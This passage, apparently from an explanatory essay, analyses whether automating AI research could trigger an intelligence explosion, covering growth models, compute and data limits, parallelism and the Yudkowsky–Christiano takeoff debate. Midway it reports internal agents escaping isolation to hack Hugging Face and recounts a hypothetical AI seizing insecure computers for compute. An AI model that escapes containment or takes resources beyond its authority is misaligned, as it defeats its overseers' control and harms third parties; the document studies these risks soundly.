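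The data are too limited to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. This problem affects the pessimistic estimate most, because that estimate depends on the number of large experiments, and assuming a constant ratio means assuming that this number never changed.

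Forethought argues that better algorithms would ease the shortage by reducing the computation each experiment needs. That works if experiments stay the same size, but not if they have to grow with the largest model, because the same algorithms let the company train a larger one. The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Encouragingly, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But if the ability to extrapolate doesn't improve, it raises the number of possible experiments only once. In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model, machines would have to keep getting better at extrapolating for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

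Machine labour might make up for scarce compute for a while. Forethought suggests that abundant machine labour could catch mistakes before an experiment runs, stop the experiment as soon as the answer is clear, and compare each result with every earlier one. It could also work on scaffolds and prompts, which need little compute to test, although AIDE², which changed only scaffolds, seemed to level off. Scarce compute looks like the limit most likely to stop the loop outright, and companies could measure its effect. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labour and compute to see what limits them. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of machine labour, and cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff or twice the chips.

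### Data

Better algorithms may not produce a better model if there is no new data to train it on. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems that are more capable than they are.

Data could matter more than the growth equation implies. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as filtering out bad text or buying better examples. Filtering seems to be a gain developers can make only once. If much of the historical *r* came from gains like that, it would be a poor guide to the future. But they also cite work finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage of data less serious.

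The usual reply is that models can produce their own training data where a program can check the results. This may be enough for a loop that only has to improve AI research, because much of that research is scored. Machines could also design the practice tasks, as some systems described earlier already do. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to limit what the resulting systems can do outside research than to stop the loop.

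### Training runs and the time between rounds

The growth equation models improvement as continuous, as if each discovery immediately made every machine researcher better, so it leaves out the months that a training run can take.

Forethought replies that the length of a training run is a choice. If machines made training 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of three to shorten the run and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. If it split the gains roughly this way every time, each run would be shorter than the last. Laboratories would have a strong reason to shorten runs, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

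Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, and examines what happens if it can't keep getting shorter. Ord compares the loop to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl grows in steps. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds can happen by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the infinite growth the equation predicts when *r* is above 1 can't happen, no matter how large the improvements are.

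Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them have a finite sum. Halving the time with each generation, as in Solomonoff's calculation, is fast enough, but generations of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on are not, because their sum grows without limit. If the times shrink fast enough, the improvements don't need to get larger from one generation to the next.

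The delay that rules out infinite growth, which nobody in this debate seems to expect, also affects the 17-month example. By the end of that example, efficiency doubles about every two weeks. To keep up, a laboratory whose rounds took a month would have to make its systems four times as efficient in a single round, using machines that had not yet benefited from any of that round's gains.

A minimum generation time still permits very fast progress. If each round improved efficiency by 30% and took a month, efficiency would rise 23-fold in a year, compared with about sixfold at the current doubling time of 4.5 months. If each round took a week instead, it would rise more than 800,000-fold. Ord notes that some loops can take seconds, such as an agent redesigning its own scaffold, while others can take decades, such as improving chipmaking. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements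 quickly because each covers only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. The speed of an explosion would then depend mainly on how much machines could shorten the slower loops, such as pretraining.

Ord finds it plausible that growth would be steady while people do the research, accelerate as machines take over and shorten the rounds, and become steady again, at a much higher rate, once the rounds can't get any shorter. It would then level off as the systems approach some ceiling, which could come from the chips, the type of algorithm or the available data, and need not be near the limits of intelligence. Forethought thinks the ceiling is unlikely to lie just above human level. The first systems able to automate AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist.

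## Machine attempts compared with human research effort

The condition *r* > 1 applies once machines do all the research. While people still do some of it, the loop is weaker because a software gain speeds up only the machines' part of the work. The difference depends on the machine share, *s*, the fraction of effective research effort that machines supply.

### How large the machine share has to be

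Let total research effort be *E* = *H* + *kA*, where *H* is human effort and *kA* is machine effort. Machine effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency because the stock of chips is fixed. The machine share is *s* = *kA*/(*H* + *kA*).

Suppose efficiency rises by 1% while the number of people stays the same. Machine effort also rises by 1%, so total effort rises by *s* per cent. In the growth equation, this raises the growth rate of efficiency by *λs* per cent. But ideas are now slightly harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by *β* per cent. Progress therefore accelerates only if *λs* is larger than *β*, which is the same as

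*s* > 1/*r*.

The table applies this to the lowest and highest central estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite, and to 1.39, which follows from their averages.

| Returns to research effort, *r* | Machine share needed | Machine effort needed beside 1,000 units of human effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 5,000 |
| 1.39 | 72% | 2,600 |
| 1.9 | 53% | 1,100 |

If *r* is 1 or less, no machine share is large enough.

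These thresholds are illustrative because the sum *H* + *kA* treats machine effort as a perfect substitute for human effort on any task. If some steps need people, extra machine effort adds less than its share suggests and the threshold is higher. The calculation also leaves out machines learning to do new kinds of task, which could raise machine effort faster than efficiency and so lower the threshold. It also assumes that *r*, which is based on human research, stays the same for mixed teams.

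Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of human effort and 50 of machine effort, so machines contribute just under 5% of the total. Doubling the machine effort raises total effort from 1,050 to 1,100, an increase of 4.8%. If better algorithms caused the doubling, *A* has also doubled, and the next improvements are harder to find. With *r* at 1.39, the laboratory would need about 1,730 units of effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Machines would supply 100 of them, so human effort would have to rise from 1,000 to about 1,630.

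If the laboratory hired nobody and bought no chips, the growth rate would fall by almost half over that first doubling and would keep falling. The machine share would reach 72% after nearly six doublings of efficiency, when software would be improving at about a tenth of its original pace. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, reaching that share would take about 11 years. For most of that time, the loop's main effect would be to make the slowdown a little milder.

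Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. When machines account for 5% of research effort, this hiring adds far more to the total than any plausible gain in the machines' efficiency.

A company could estimate its machine share from its budget. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company spends efficiently, its research effort grows at the average of the growth rates of its inputs (people, experiment compute and the computation that runs research systems), weighted by spending. If running research systems takes 5% of the budget, making them 10% more productive adds about half a per cent to research effort. No company has published the share of its budget that goes to running these systems. The fraction of code that machines write is a poor substitute, because writing code may be a small part of what limits the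 research.

### Millions of machine researchers

The balance changes greatly if machines reach expert level. Chan and colleagues calculate their workforce of millions by dividing the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a company can generate in a day by the number one machine needs for a day's research. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues put the workforce at 2 million to 200 million.

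The 500,000 tokens measure how much text a model writes in a working day, not whether that text is worth a day of an expert's time. The estimate also assumes that models use as much computation as they do today. If expert-level work took 100 times as much, the middle figure would fall to 200,000. The estimate assumes that every chip now serving customers is used for research, and it leaves out the computation needed for experiments.

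If 5,000 human researchers each supply one unit of effort, machines would need to supply about 13,000 units to reach the 72% threshold. Twenty million machines could do that even if each were worth only one 1,500th of a person. But this calculation assumes that the contributions of very weak researchers can be added together, and many weak attempts at solving a problem may not produce a good solution.

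### What more attempts buy

Suppose a laboratory makes many independent attempts at the same problem and keeps only the best. If the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected quality of the best one depends only on the number of attempts, their average quality and how widely their quality varies (the standard deviation).

| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected true quality of the top scorer, if scores correlate 0.5 with quality |
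|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Suppose that proposed changes to a training program leave its running time unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of 1,000 changes then saves about 3.2% of the time, and the best of a million saves 4.9%. A system whose average proposal was 1.6 standard deviations better would do as well with 1,000 attempts as the original system does with a million.

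The last column matters because a laboratory has to choose an attempt by its score, and part of a high score may be luck or a flaw in the test. When the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the expected gain is half what it would be if scores matched quality perfectly. Raising the correlation to 0.75 would make the top scorer among 1,000 attempts as good, on average, as the top scorer among a million at 0.5. Better tests can therefore improve the result as much as a thousandfold increase in attempts, and they probably cost less.

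In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured this problem with programs that design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. Each search kept the scaffold that scored best on a small set of questions. On new questions, the winners' accuracy dropped by more than 10%, compared with about 5% for a simple scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The new questions were probably harder, but the winners' scores also fell when the researchers tested them ten more times on the original questions, which showed that the searches had partly selected for luck. Testing the most promising fifth of the candidates more thoroughly led to a better choice and used about half the resources needed to test all of them that thoroughly.

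The table can also understate the benefit of making more attempts. A normal distribution makes extreme successes very rare, but research may occasionally produce an idea far better than the next best. Under some distributions where such ideas are more common, making a hundred times as many attempts makes the best one ten times as good.

A laboratory can also sometimes use more than the single best attempt. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each success speeds up a different part of the training program, a million attempts yield a thousand improvements that the laboratory can use together. The number of attempts therefore matters most when the improvements combine, and much less when the attempts are alternative answers to one question, such as which network design to use for the next large model.

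### Skill or the number of trials

Architecture search offers an early test of whether automated research succeeds through skill or through the number of trials. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, replaced the trained search program with random choice. They trained many random designs briefly, continued only with the promising ones, and compared the results with those published for ENAS, a search in which a trained controller proposes designs that share parameters.

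On a benchmark of small photographs, random search produced a network with an error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.89% for ENAS. On a text benchmark, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Earlier comparisons had made random search look much worse, in some cases because researchers had allowed it only a few tries. DARTS, a method that adjusts the design gradually during training, still beat this version of random search. But when Li and Talwalkar let the random designs share parameters, random search did about as well as DARTS on photographs and set a record for architecture search on text.

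Much of the success that people had credited to learned search therefore came from trying many designs and from the choice of designs to try. The random search drew from the same set of designs as DARTS. Experts had defined that set by specifying small building blocks and the ways to connect them, so a random choice from it is probably already a reasonable network.

Language models should have an advantage over random search because they have learned something about what tends to work. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Karpathy's autoresearch task. The researchers gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and ran each one three times. All methods started from about 0.991 bits per byte.

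| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 numerical and design settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | The same 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Language model (Claude Opus 4.6) | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a standard statistical method | The 14 settings | 0.9768 |
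| Centaur, a statistical method with Claude Opus 4.6 | The 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Each run took five minutes, so every method in the table completed about 250 to 290 runs, not counting those that ran out of memory. The differences in their results therefore come from what each method tried. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the starting point by almost four times as much as random search did. The language model's skill also mattered, since a much smaller model that could edit the code made no improvement.

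But TPE, which has no built-in knowledge of language models, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6. It keeps a statistical record of which settings have worked and samples more often from the promising ones. The language models were bad at keeping track of past results. Two methods that showed Qwen3.5-27B the full history of trials ran out of memory about as often as random search. Centaur got the best result by combining a statistical method with a language model, which received the statistical method's records and proposed about 30% of the trials. Three runs per method are too few for the gap between TPE and Claude Opus 4.6 to be meaningful, but their lead over random search is large. The comparison also leaves out the time the language models took to choose settings, which favours them.

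Some of the apparent skill of language models comes from starting at a sensible point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) studied the tuning of models that make predictions from tables of data. The language model it tested seemed to find good settings quickly, but only because the search began from a good default. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points. Standard search methods that started from the same default caught up within a few trials and then overtook it.

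These comparisons set a language model against methods that use no knowledge of machine learning. Gideoni and colleagues instead kept the language model and removed the search procedure around it. They asked a model to write many programs from scratch and selected the best one. With a budget of $20 per method per problem, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate program-evolving search, on four of nine mathematical problems. A second simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts are rough.

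Independent attempts did worse in machine learning competitions. They matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, in only two of ten, while the method that reused earlier programs did so in six. Reuse probably helps more here because a good solution takes many rounds of repair and adjustment.

For one of the nine problems, a change in how people stated the problem had a larger effect than any search method. The aim was to lower a mathematical bound, and every search brought it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then changed the formulation, which none of the systems could have done, so that programs could search a wider class of functions. With this change, every method reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large as the first.

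Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, found a simpler way to reuse results. Their program shows a language model the best solution so far, asks for hundreds of edits, and keeps the best edit if it is at least as good as that solution. One test was to fit 26 circles into a square while making the sum of their radii as large as possible. A small open model beat every earlier published result in 14 rounds of 512 attempts, though its lead over AlphaEvolve was less than 0.01%. Building on the best solution did better than the same number of independent attempts on this problem and on one about overlapping functions, but there was no clear difference on a third problem, about sets of numbers.

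Beck and colleagues also tried to improve the model itself during the search by changing its parameters in directions that had led to higher scores. This raised the average score, but the best score was lower than when they changed the parameters at random.

Skill clearly matters, but most of it lies in the model's knowledge, the choice of problem and the reuse of good results, while elaborate search procedures add little. That is a problem for a loop like AIDE², which rewrites only the code around a fixed model. A loop that retrained the model to make better proposals would work on a more valuable part of the system, although Beck and colleagues' attempt shows that such training can fail.

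### Limits on parallel work

The attempts in these experiments numbered in the hundreds or thousands. A workforce of millions would begin to duplicate work. Suppose that 10,000 useful ideas are within reach and that each attempt picks one at random. Then 10,000 attempts cover about 63% of them. Another 10,000 raise that to 86%, so doubling the work adds only about a third more ideas. After 100,000 attempts almost no ideas are left, and further attempts are useless until some of the discoveries open up new ones.

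Copies of one model are likely to duplicate each other's work more than different people would. In the weak-to-strong experiment described earlier, nine agents that chose their own research directions soon converged on a few. Shared tendencies also reduce the gain from picking the best attempt. If half the variance in quality is shared by all the copies, the best of a million attempts is expected to be 3.4 standard deviations above the average, barely more than the 3.2 expected from 1,000 independent attempts.

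The economist Phil Trammell thinks that standard models of an intelligence explosion handle parallel research badly. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between research and manufacturing. A company that doubles all its inputs can build a second factory and make at least twice as many goods, but one that doubles its research inputs may get the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

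The growth equation allows for some duplication through the exponent *λ*, but it doesn't limit how fast a large enough workforce can make progress. Going from 5,000 researchers to 20 million is a 4,000-fold increase. With Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 for *λ*, the equation implies progress about 110,000 times as fast, or a year's worth in under five minutes. Trammell uses a robot factory to show why this can't be right. However many engineers join, the factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before the next one can build on it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models may not hold for enormous amounts of research labour.

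Trammell therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for managing a team of AI agents is one example. At any moment, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

Two things limit how much AI research can happen in parallel. First, many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, especially in training, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. On Karpathy's task, at most 288 five-minute runs can follow one another in a day, however many agents are working. This matters because the best results in the mathematical searches built on earlier ones. The second limit is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they can make different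 plans and learn from one another's results.

Progress after full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growing workforce, the usual results hold, and *r* > 1 leads to acceleration. If it falls behind the workforce but still improves faster than the technology the research is producing, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress only once.

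Machines have some advantages over people as team members. A new copy starts with everything its predecessor had learned, and copies can share code and records without any training period. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. Developers might also be able to make copies more varied than any human team, though today's copies are much less varied. A machine workforce could also improve by becoming more intelligent instead of larger, which would make the limit on numbers matter less.

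Nobody has measured this limit. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed problem, such as improving the NanoGPT training record, and a fixed period to work on it, then finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that point moves. Until someone does this, the estimate of 2 million to 200 million researchers is best read as how much machine labour a company could afford, which may be far more than it could use.

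### Where the growth in machine effort comes from

Machine effort could grow greatly without much recursive self-improvement. It grows when a company buys more chips or moves chips from other work to research, and when people discover better algorithms, as they did before machines could help. Only improvements that would not happen without machine research are recursive.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The chip stock therefore doubles about 1.7 times a year, and algorithmic efficiency about 1.6 times. The table is based on the assumptions that research gets a constant fraction of the chips and that people and machines deserve credit for new algorithms in proportion to their effort.

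| Situation | Growth in machine effort due to purchased compute | Due to improvements people would have found anyway | Due to machine research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine share of 5%, algorithms improving at the current pace | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Machine share of 72%, algorithms improving at the current pace | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Machine share of 90%, algorithms improving ten times as fast | 10% | 9% | 81% |

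At a share of 5%, purchases and human discoveries account for almost all the growth. A company whose machine workforce grew tenfold in a year could wrongly conclude that the machines were building one another. Moving chips between uses can have an even larger effect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Better algorithms, at threefold a year, would have multiplied the work done on each chip by only about 1.7 over the same period. The share can't keep growing this fast for long, because it must have started at 1% or less and can't exceed 100%.

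Replacing people with machines that do the same work equally fast adds nothing to the last column. The machines' share of the effort rises, but the replacement itself doesn't make algorithms improve any faster. The company may save money, however, and may spend it on more chips.

The recursive part can matter before it is the largest source of growth in machine effort. In the 72% row, the share is just enough for the loop to sustain itself with *r* at 1.39, yet machine research accounts for only about a third of that growth. Steady chip purchases and hiring can also speed up progress, but progress that depends on them slows when they slow. This is why Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that continues with human labour and compute held fixed.

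Cunningham and colleagues also estimate, without using the machine share, how far the loop is from sustaining itself. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By their estimate, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which comes to about 9% a point when spread over the 16 points gained since Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true gain per point is probably below 9%. But the gain per point does seem to be rising, and an average over the whole period would hide a recent increase.

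The number of attempts matters more than self-improvement only to the extent that the extra attempts come from buying more computing power. If machines learn to run twice as many copies of themselves on the same chips, the extra attempts are a product of self-improvement, even if no single copy has become more skilled. This form of self-improvement is much stronger when the copies' discoveries combine than when the copies compete to answer one question, because a thousandfold increase in competing copies improves the expected best answer by only 1.6 standard deviations.

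If a shortage of chips or electricity stopped a laboratory from adding chips, all the growth in its machine effort would come from better algorithms. At a machine share of 72%, most of that growth would be recursive, while at 5% nearly all of it would still come from people. The loop would therefore supply a larger fraction of the growth, but its discoveries would become harder to test because the laboratory would have no additional compute for experiments.

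## Whether machine research takes over gradually or at a threshold

In the examples above, the machine share has to rise from a few per cent to well over half before the loop can sustain itself. That could take years, as machines take over one kind of task after another, or it could happen almost at once after a single advance. People who expect a sudden change think partial self-improvement achieves little until a system can improve most of its own design. People who expect a gradual change think a system that does some of the research badly will come long before one that does all of it well.

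### The chain reaction

On the threshold view, early systems can improve only some parts of their own design. They improve those parts quickly and then run out of gains, because the rest still depends on people. Eventually an advance lets them improve enough parts that each gain leads to more than one further gain, and progress becomes self-sustaining. Until then, people do most of the research and the world looks much as it did before.

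*Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives two examples of self-improvers that stall. One is a variant of the optimizing compiler that searches for ways to speed up a program until its time runs out, so a faster version of it finds more of them. If the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24% and the third to 24.8%. Each gain is a fifth of the last, so the total never passes 25%. The other example is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It followed rules of thumb and could change them, including its rules for changing rules. EURISKO became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a person. But its changes led to too few further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules.

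Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile comes from *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay published the day before. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of uranium and graphite. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits, and some of these split other atoms. The number *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. A chain of splits dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place and the control rods far enough out, *k* was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the experiment. At 0.9994 it would have levelled off, so a pile of 57 layers could behave very differently from one of 56.

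Yudkowsky argued in *Hard Takeoff* that a system improving itself should either stall or accelerate explosively, because progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He expected the main jump to come when a system could do AI theory as human researchers do.

More computing power might also push a slow improver over the threshold. Yudkowsky imagined a system on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gains perhaps 10,000 times as much processing power. Even if that made it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement would run on far more hardware and so lead to more improvements. Such a break-in no longer sounds far-fetched. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200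 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on security tests, got onto the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face, though they were looking for private information rather than computing power. A laboratory could legally produce a smaller version of the same effect by moving its own chips to research.

### What happens before *k* reaches 1

Yudkowsky called the comparison with the pile inexact because a pile repeats the same reaction, while a self-improving system has to find a new improvement each time. Even if the comparison were exact, it would support a sudden takeover less than it seems to.

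Fermi's team had plenty of warning before their pile reached the threshold. As they pulled out the last control rod in steps, the radiation rose and levelled off several times before it started to climb without stopping. A pile below the threshold behaves like this because stray neutrons keep starting new chains of fissions. If each fission causes *k* more on average, the fission rate settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times the rate the stray neutrons would cause directly, which is twice as high when *k* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and a thousand times when it is 0.999.

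Human discoveries can start chains of improvements in AI research, as stray neutrons start chain reactions in a reactor. Suppose that each improvement, by a person or a machine, leads machines to make an average of *k* more. At a *k* of 0.5, the field will settle at twice the pace people could manage alone, with machines making half of the improvements. At 0.9 it will go ten times as fast, although the loop would still die out if people stopped contributing. This model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If *k* rises gradually, research speeds up enormously before *k* reaches the threshold of 1. The threshold view therefore has to assume that *k* will jump from a low value to above 1, so that the takeover comes without warning.

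Growth can still be slow just past the threshold. When *k* is 1.0006, the reaction needs more than 1,150 rounds to double. The pile completed them in two minutes because each round took about a tenth of a second. If a round of AI research took a month, the same doubling would take 96 years. A sudden takeover therefore needs a *k* well above 1 or very short rounds, which is why Ord emphasizes how long a round takes.

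### Soares's restatement

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also worked, restated the argument in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They say it was a reply to people who thought that AI could never get far beyond human ability, or that growth would continue as usual if it did. The important conclusion, in their account, was that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave people far behind, whether or not the first such machine was a seed AI.

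Soares conceded in the post that self-improvement may not come first. Deep learning has let people build capable systems without understanding how they work, so a machine might be able to do drastic things, such as developing dangerous nanotechnology, before it can do much to improve itself. He still saw a decent chance that self-improvement would matter early on. A later reviewer disputed the post's history, pointing out that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had intended to build a seed AI, so the idea was more than a way of winning an argument.

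In the discussion below the post, Soares added that he and Yudkowsky had probably treated several thresholds as one in the past. The one that now seemed most important to him was whichever one humans had crossed and chimpanzees hadn't. He said self-improvement would add to the effect of crossing it but might not be the cause. He also thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a clean, well-understood design than in the huge, opaque networks that laboratories build.

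This makes the threshold view harder to refute but less relevant to narrow research systems, because a threshold in general intelligence is no particular reason to expect a jump in the ability to train models.

### Christiano's gradual view

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the main alternative in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that a mediocre self-improver will come before a great one, because a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that the mediocre one will already have large effects. Humans and chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, since a small biological difference had enormous consequences. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI system useful.

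Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would precede a great self-improver, but not that they would matter much or come years in advance. He thought a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month or an hour, just as the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it became critical.

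Christiano answered that machines should overtake people when they are about as fast as people. If machines then need a year to double their output, the takeover will take years. Anyone who expects a takeover only once machines can double their output in ten seconds has to explain why it didn't happen earlier, when machines were slower than that but already faster than people. The table shows his version, assuming that people contribute a constant 1 unit of research output and machine output doubles every year.

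| Years from the crossover | Machine output | Total output | Growth in the total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 6% |
| −2 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 67% |

In the table, nothing unusual happens in the year when machines match people. But the table assumes a steady doubling time, which is part of what Yudkowsky disputes, and it assumes that machines and people can do the same work.

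A gradual takeover can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Christiano called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and he gave the faster alternative about a 30% chance. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started. On this reasoning, banning automated research and later lifting the ban would make the change more abrupt than never banning it.

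In a 2022 reply to Soares, Christiano applied the same view to AI research. He expected machines to do the work that researchers already do, alongside people who would handle the parts machines couldn't. The loop might pass *k* = 1 long before anything dramatic happened, because at first it would be slow compared with human progress. He also saw no reason why machines should be unusually good at AI research, and guessed that they would surpass people at 15–60% of tasks before they did so at AI research. He called these numbers made up, and gave the range only a 50% chance of containing the true figure.

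### Jumps in other technologies

History favours the gradual view, though less than it might seem. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports around five verified cases, and several other likely ones, in which a single advance moved a technology ahead by more than about ten years of earlier progress. It also argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate. Computers have long helped people design better computers, for example, without causing an explosion in progress. The existence of a feedback loop in AI research is therefore weak evidence that the loop will come to dominate.

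AI Impacts said that quantitative models predicting very fast growth could change its mind. The growth models described earlier partly meet this condition, since most central estimates of the returns to research effort are above 1. But they mostly describe what happens after full automation, so they can't settle how suddenly full automation will arrive. The small number of historical jumps is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as AI Impacts acknowledges, a loop can accelerate very quickly without any single step being a jump.

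In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, called a sudden jump extremely unlikely because AI had advanced through many small tricks and a lot of computing power. If a jump did happen, he thought it would most likely come from combining many narrow systems. No single system would be a breakthrough, but the complete set might be far stronger than half of it. He doubted even this, because people could usually do whatever the machines couldn't.

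People can do the stages that machines can't, but only at human speed. If a research project has ten stages that each take a person 30 days and a machine one day, the project takes 300 days without machines, 155 days if machines do five stages, and 39 days if they do nine. Automating the last stage cuts the total to ten days, which makes the project about four times as fast. If a machine needs only an hour per stage, automating the last one makes the project about 73 times as fast. Gleave's jump could therefore happen even if people do the stages that haven't been automated, and faster machines would make it larger.

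Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that automating the last step would not matter so much. He expected that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be improving its output only modestly. That would be true if machines could already do the last stage somewhat worse than people, because a laboratory could then drop the human step whenever the delay outweighed the gain in quality. It would be false if machines were useless at that stage until some late advance. Research judgement is the obvious candidate for such a stage, and the fact that agents abandoned promising ideas within hours suggests that poor machine judgement can ruin a project.

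### Which work machines take over first

Christiano guesses that AI research will fall somewhere in the middle of the order in which work is automated. Chan and colleagues think it may come before most other work. AI research is digital and easy to score, and speeding it up gives the companies that would automate it an advantage over competitors. These companies also know their own work best and have the most data about it. Chan and colleagues mention some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

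*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that if laboratories put their best people on skills that speed up research, public models will spend a year or two doing other work less well than they could. Automation will then arrive gradually for researchers and more abruptly for people in other jobs, such as teachers and novelists.

Epoch AI takes the opposite side, arguing that a machine that can do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. The two positions conflict less if "first" refers to parts of the job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (O\*NET is a standard tool for describing jobs by their tasks) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. Coding has been automated earlier than most office work, while choosing questions and judging results may be automated late.

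Christiano was talking about when machines surpass people at research as a whole, and on that reading the evidence so far supports him. Chan and colleagues themselves say that AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. In 2026, agents could break into another company's systems, but when Epoch AI tried models on its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Still, machines can speed up research a great deal before they surpass people at all of it, so AI research could be the first field that AI transforms.

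### Christiano's predictions in late 2026

Christiano also recorded predictions in his 2022 reply, hoping to find a disagreement with MIRI about the next five years. The table also includes two of his claims described above.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will automate AI research by programming and running experiments much as people do, with many attempts and small steps | Most of the research systems described earlier work like this | Right so far |
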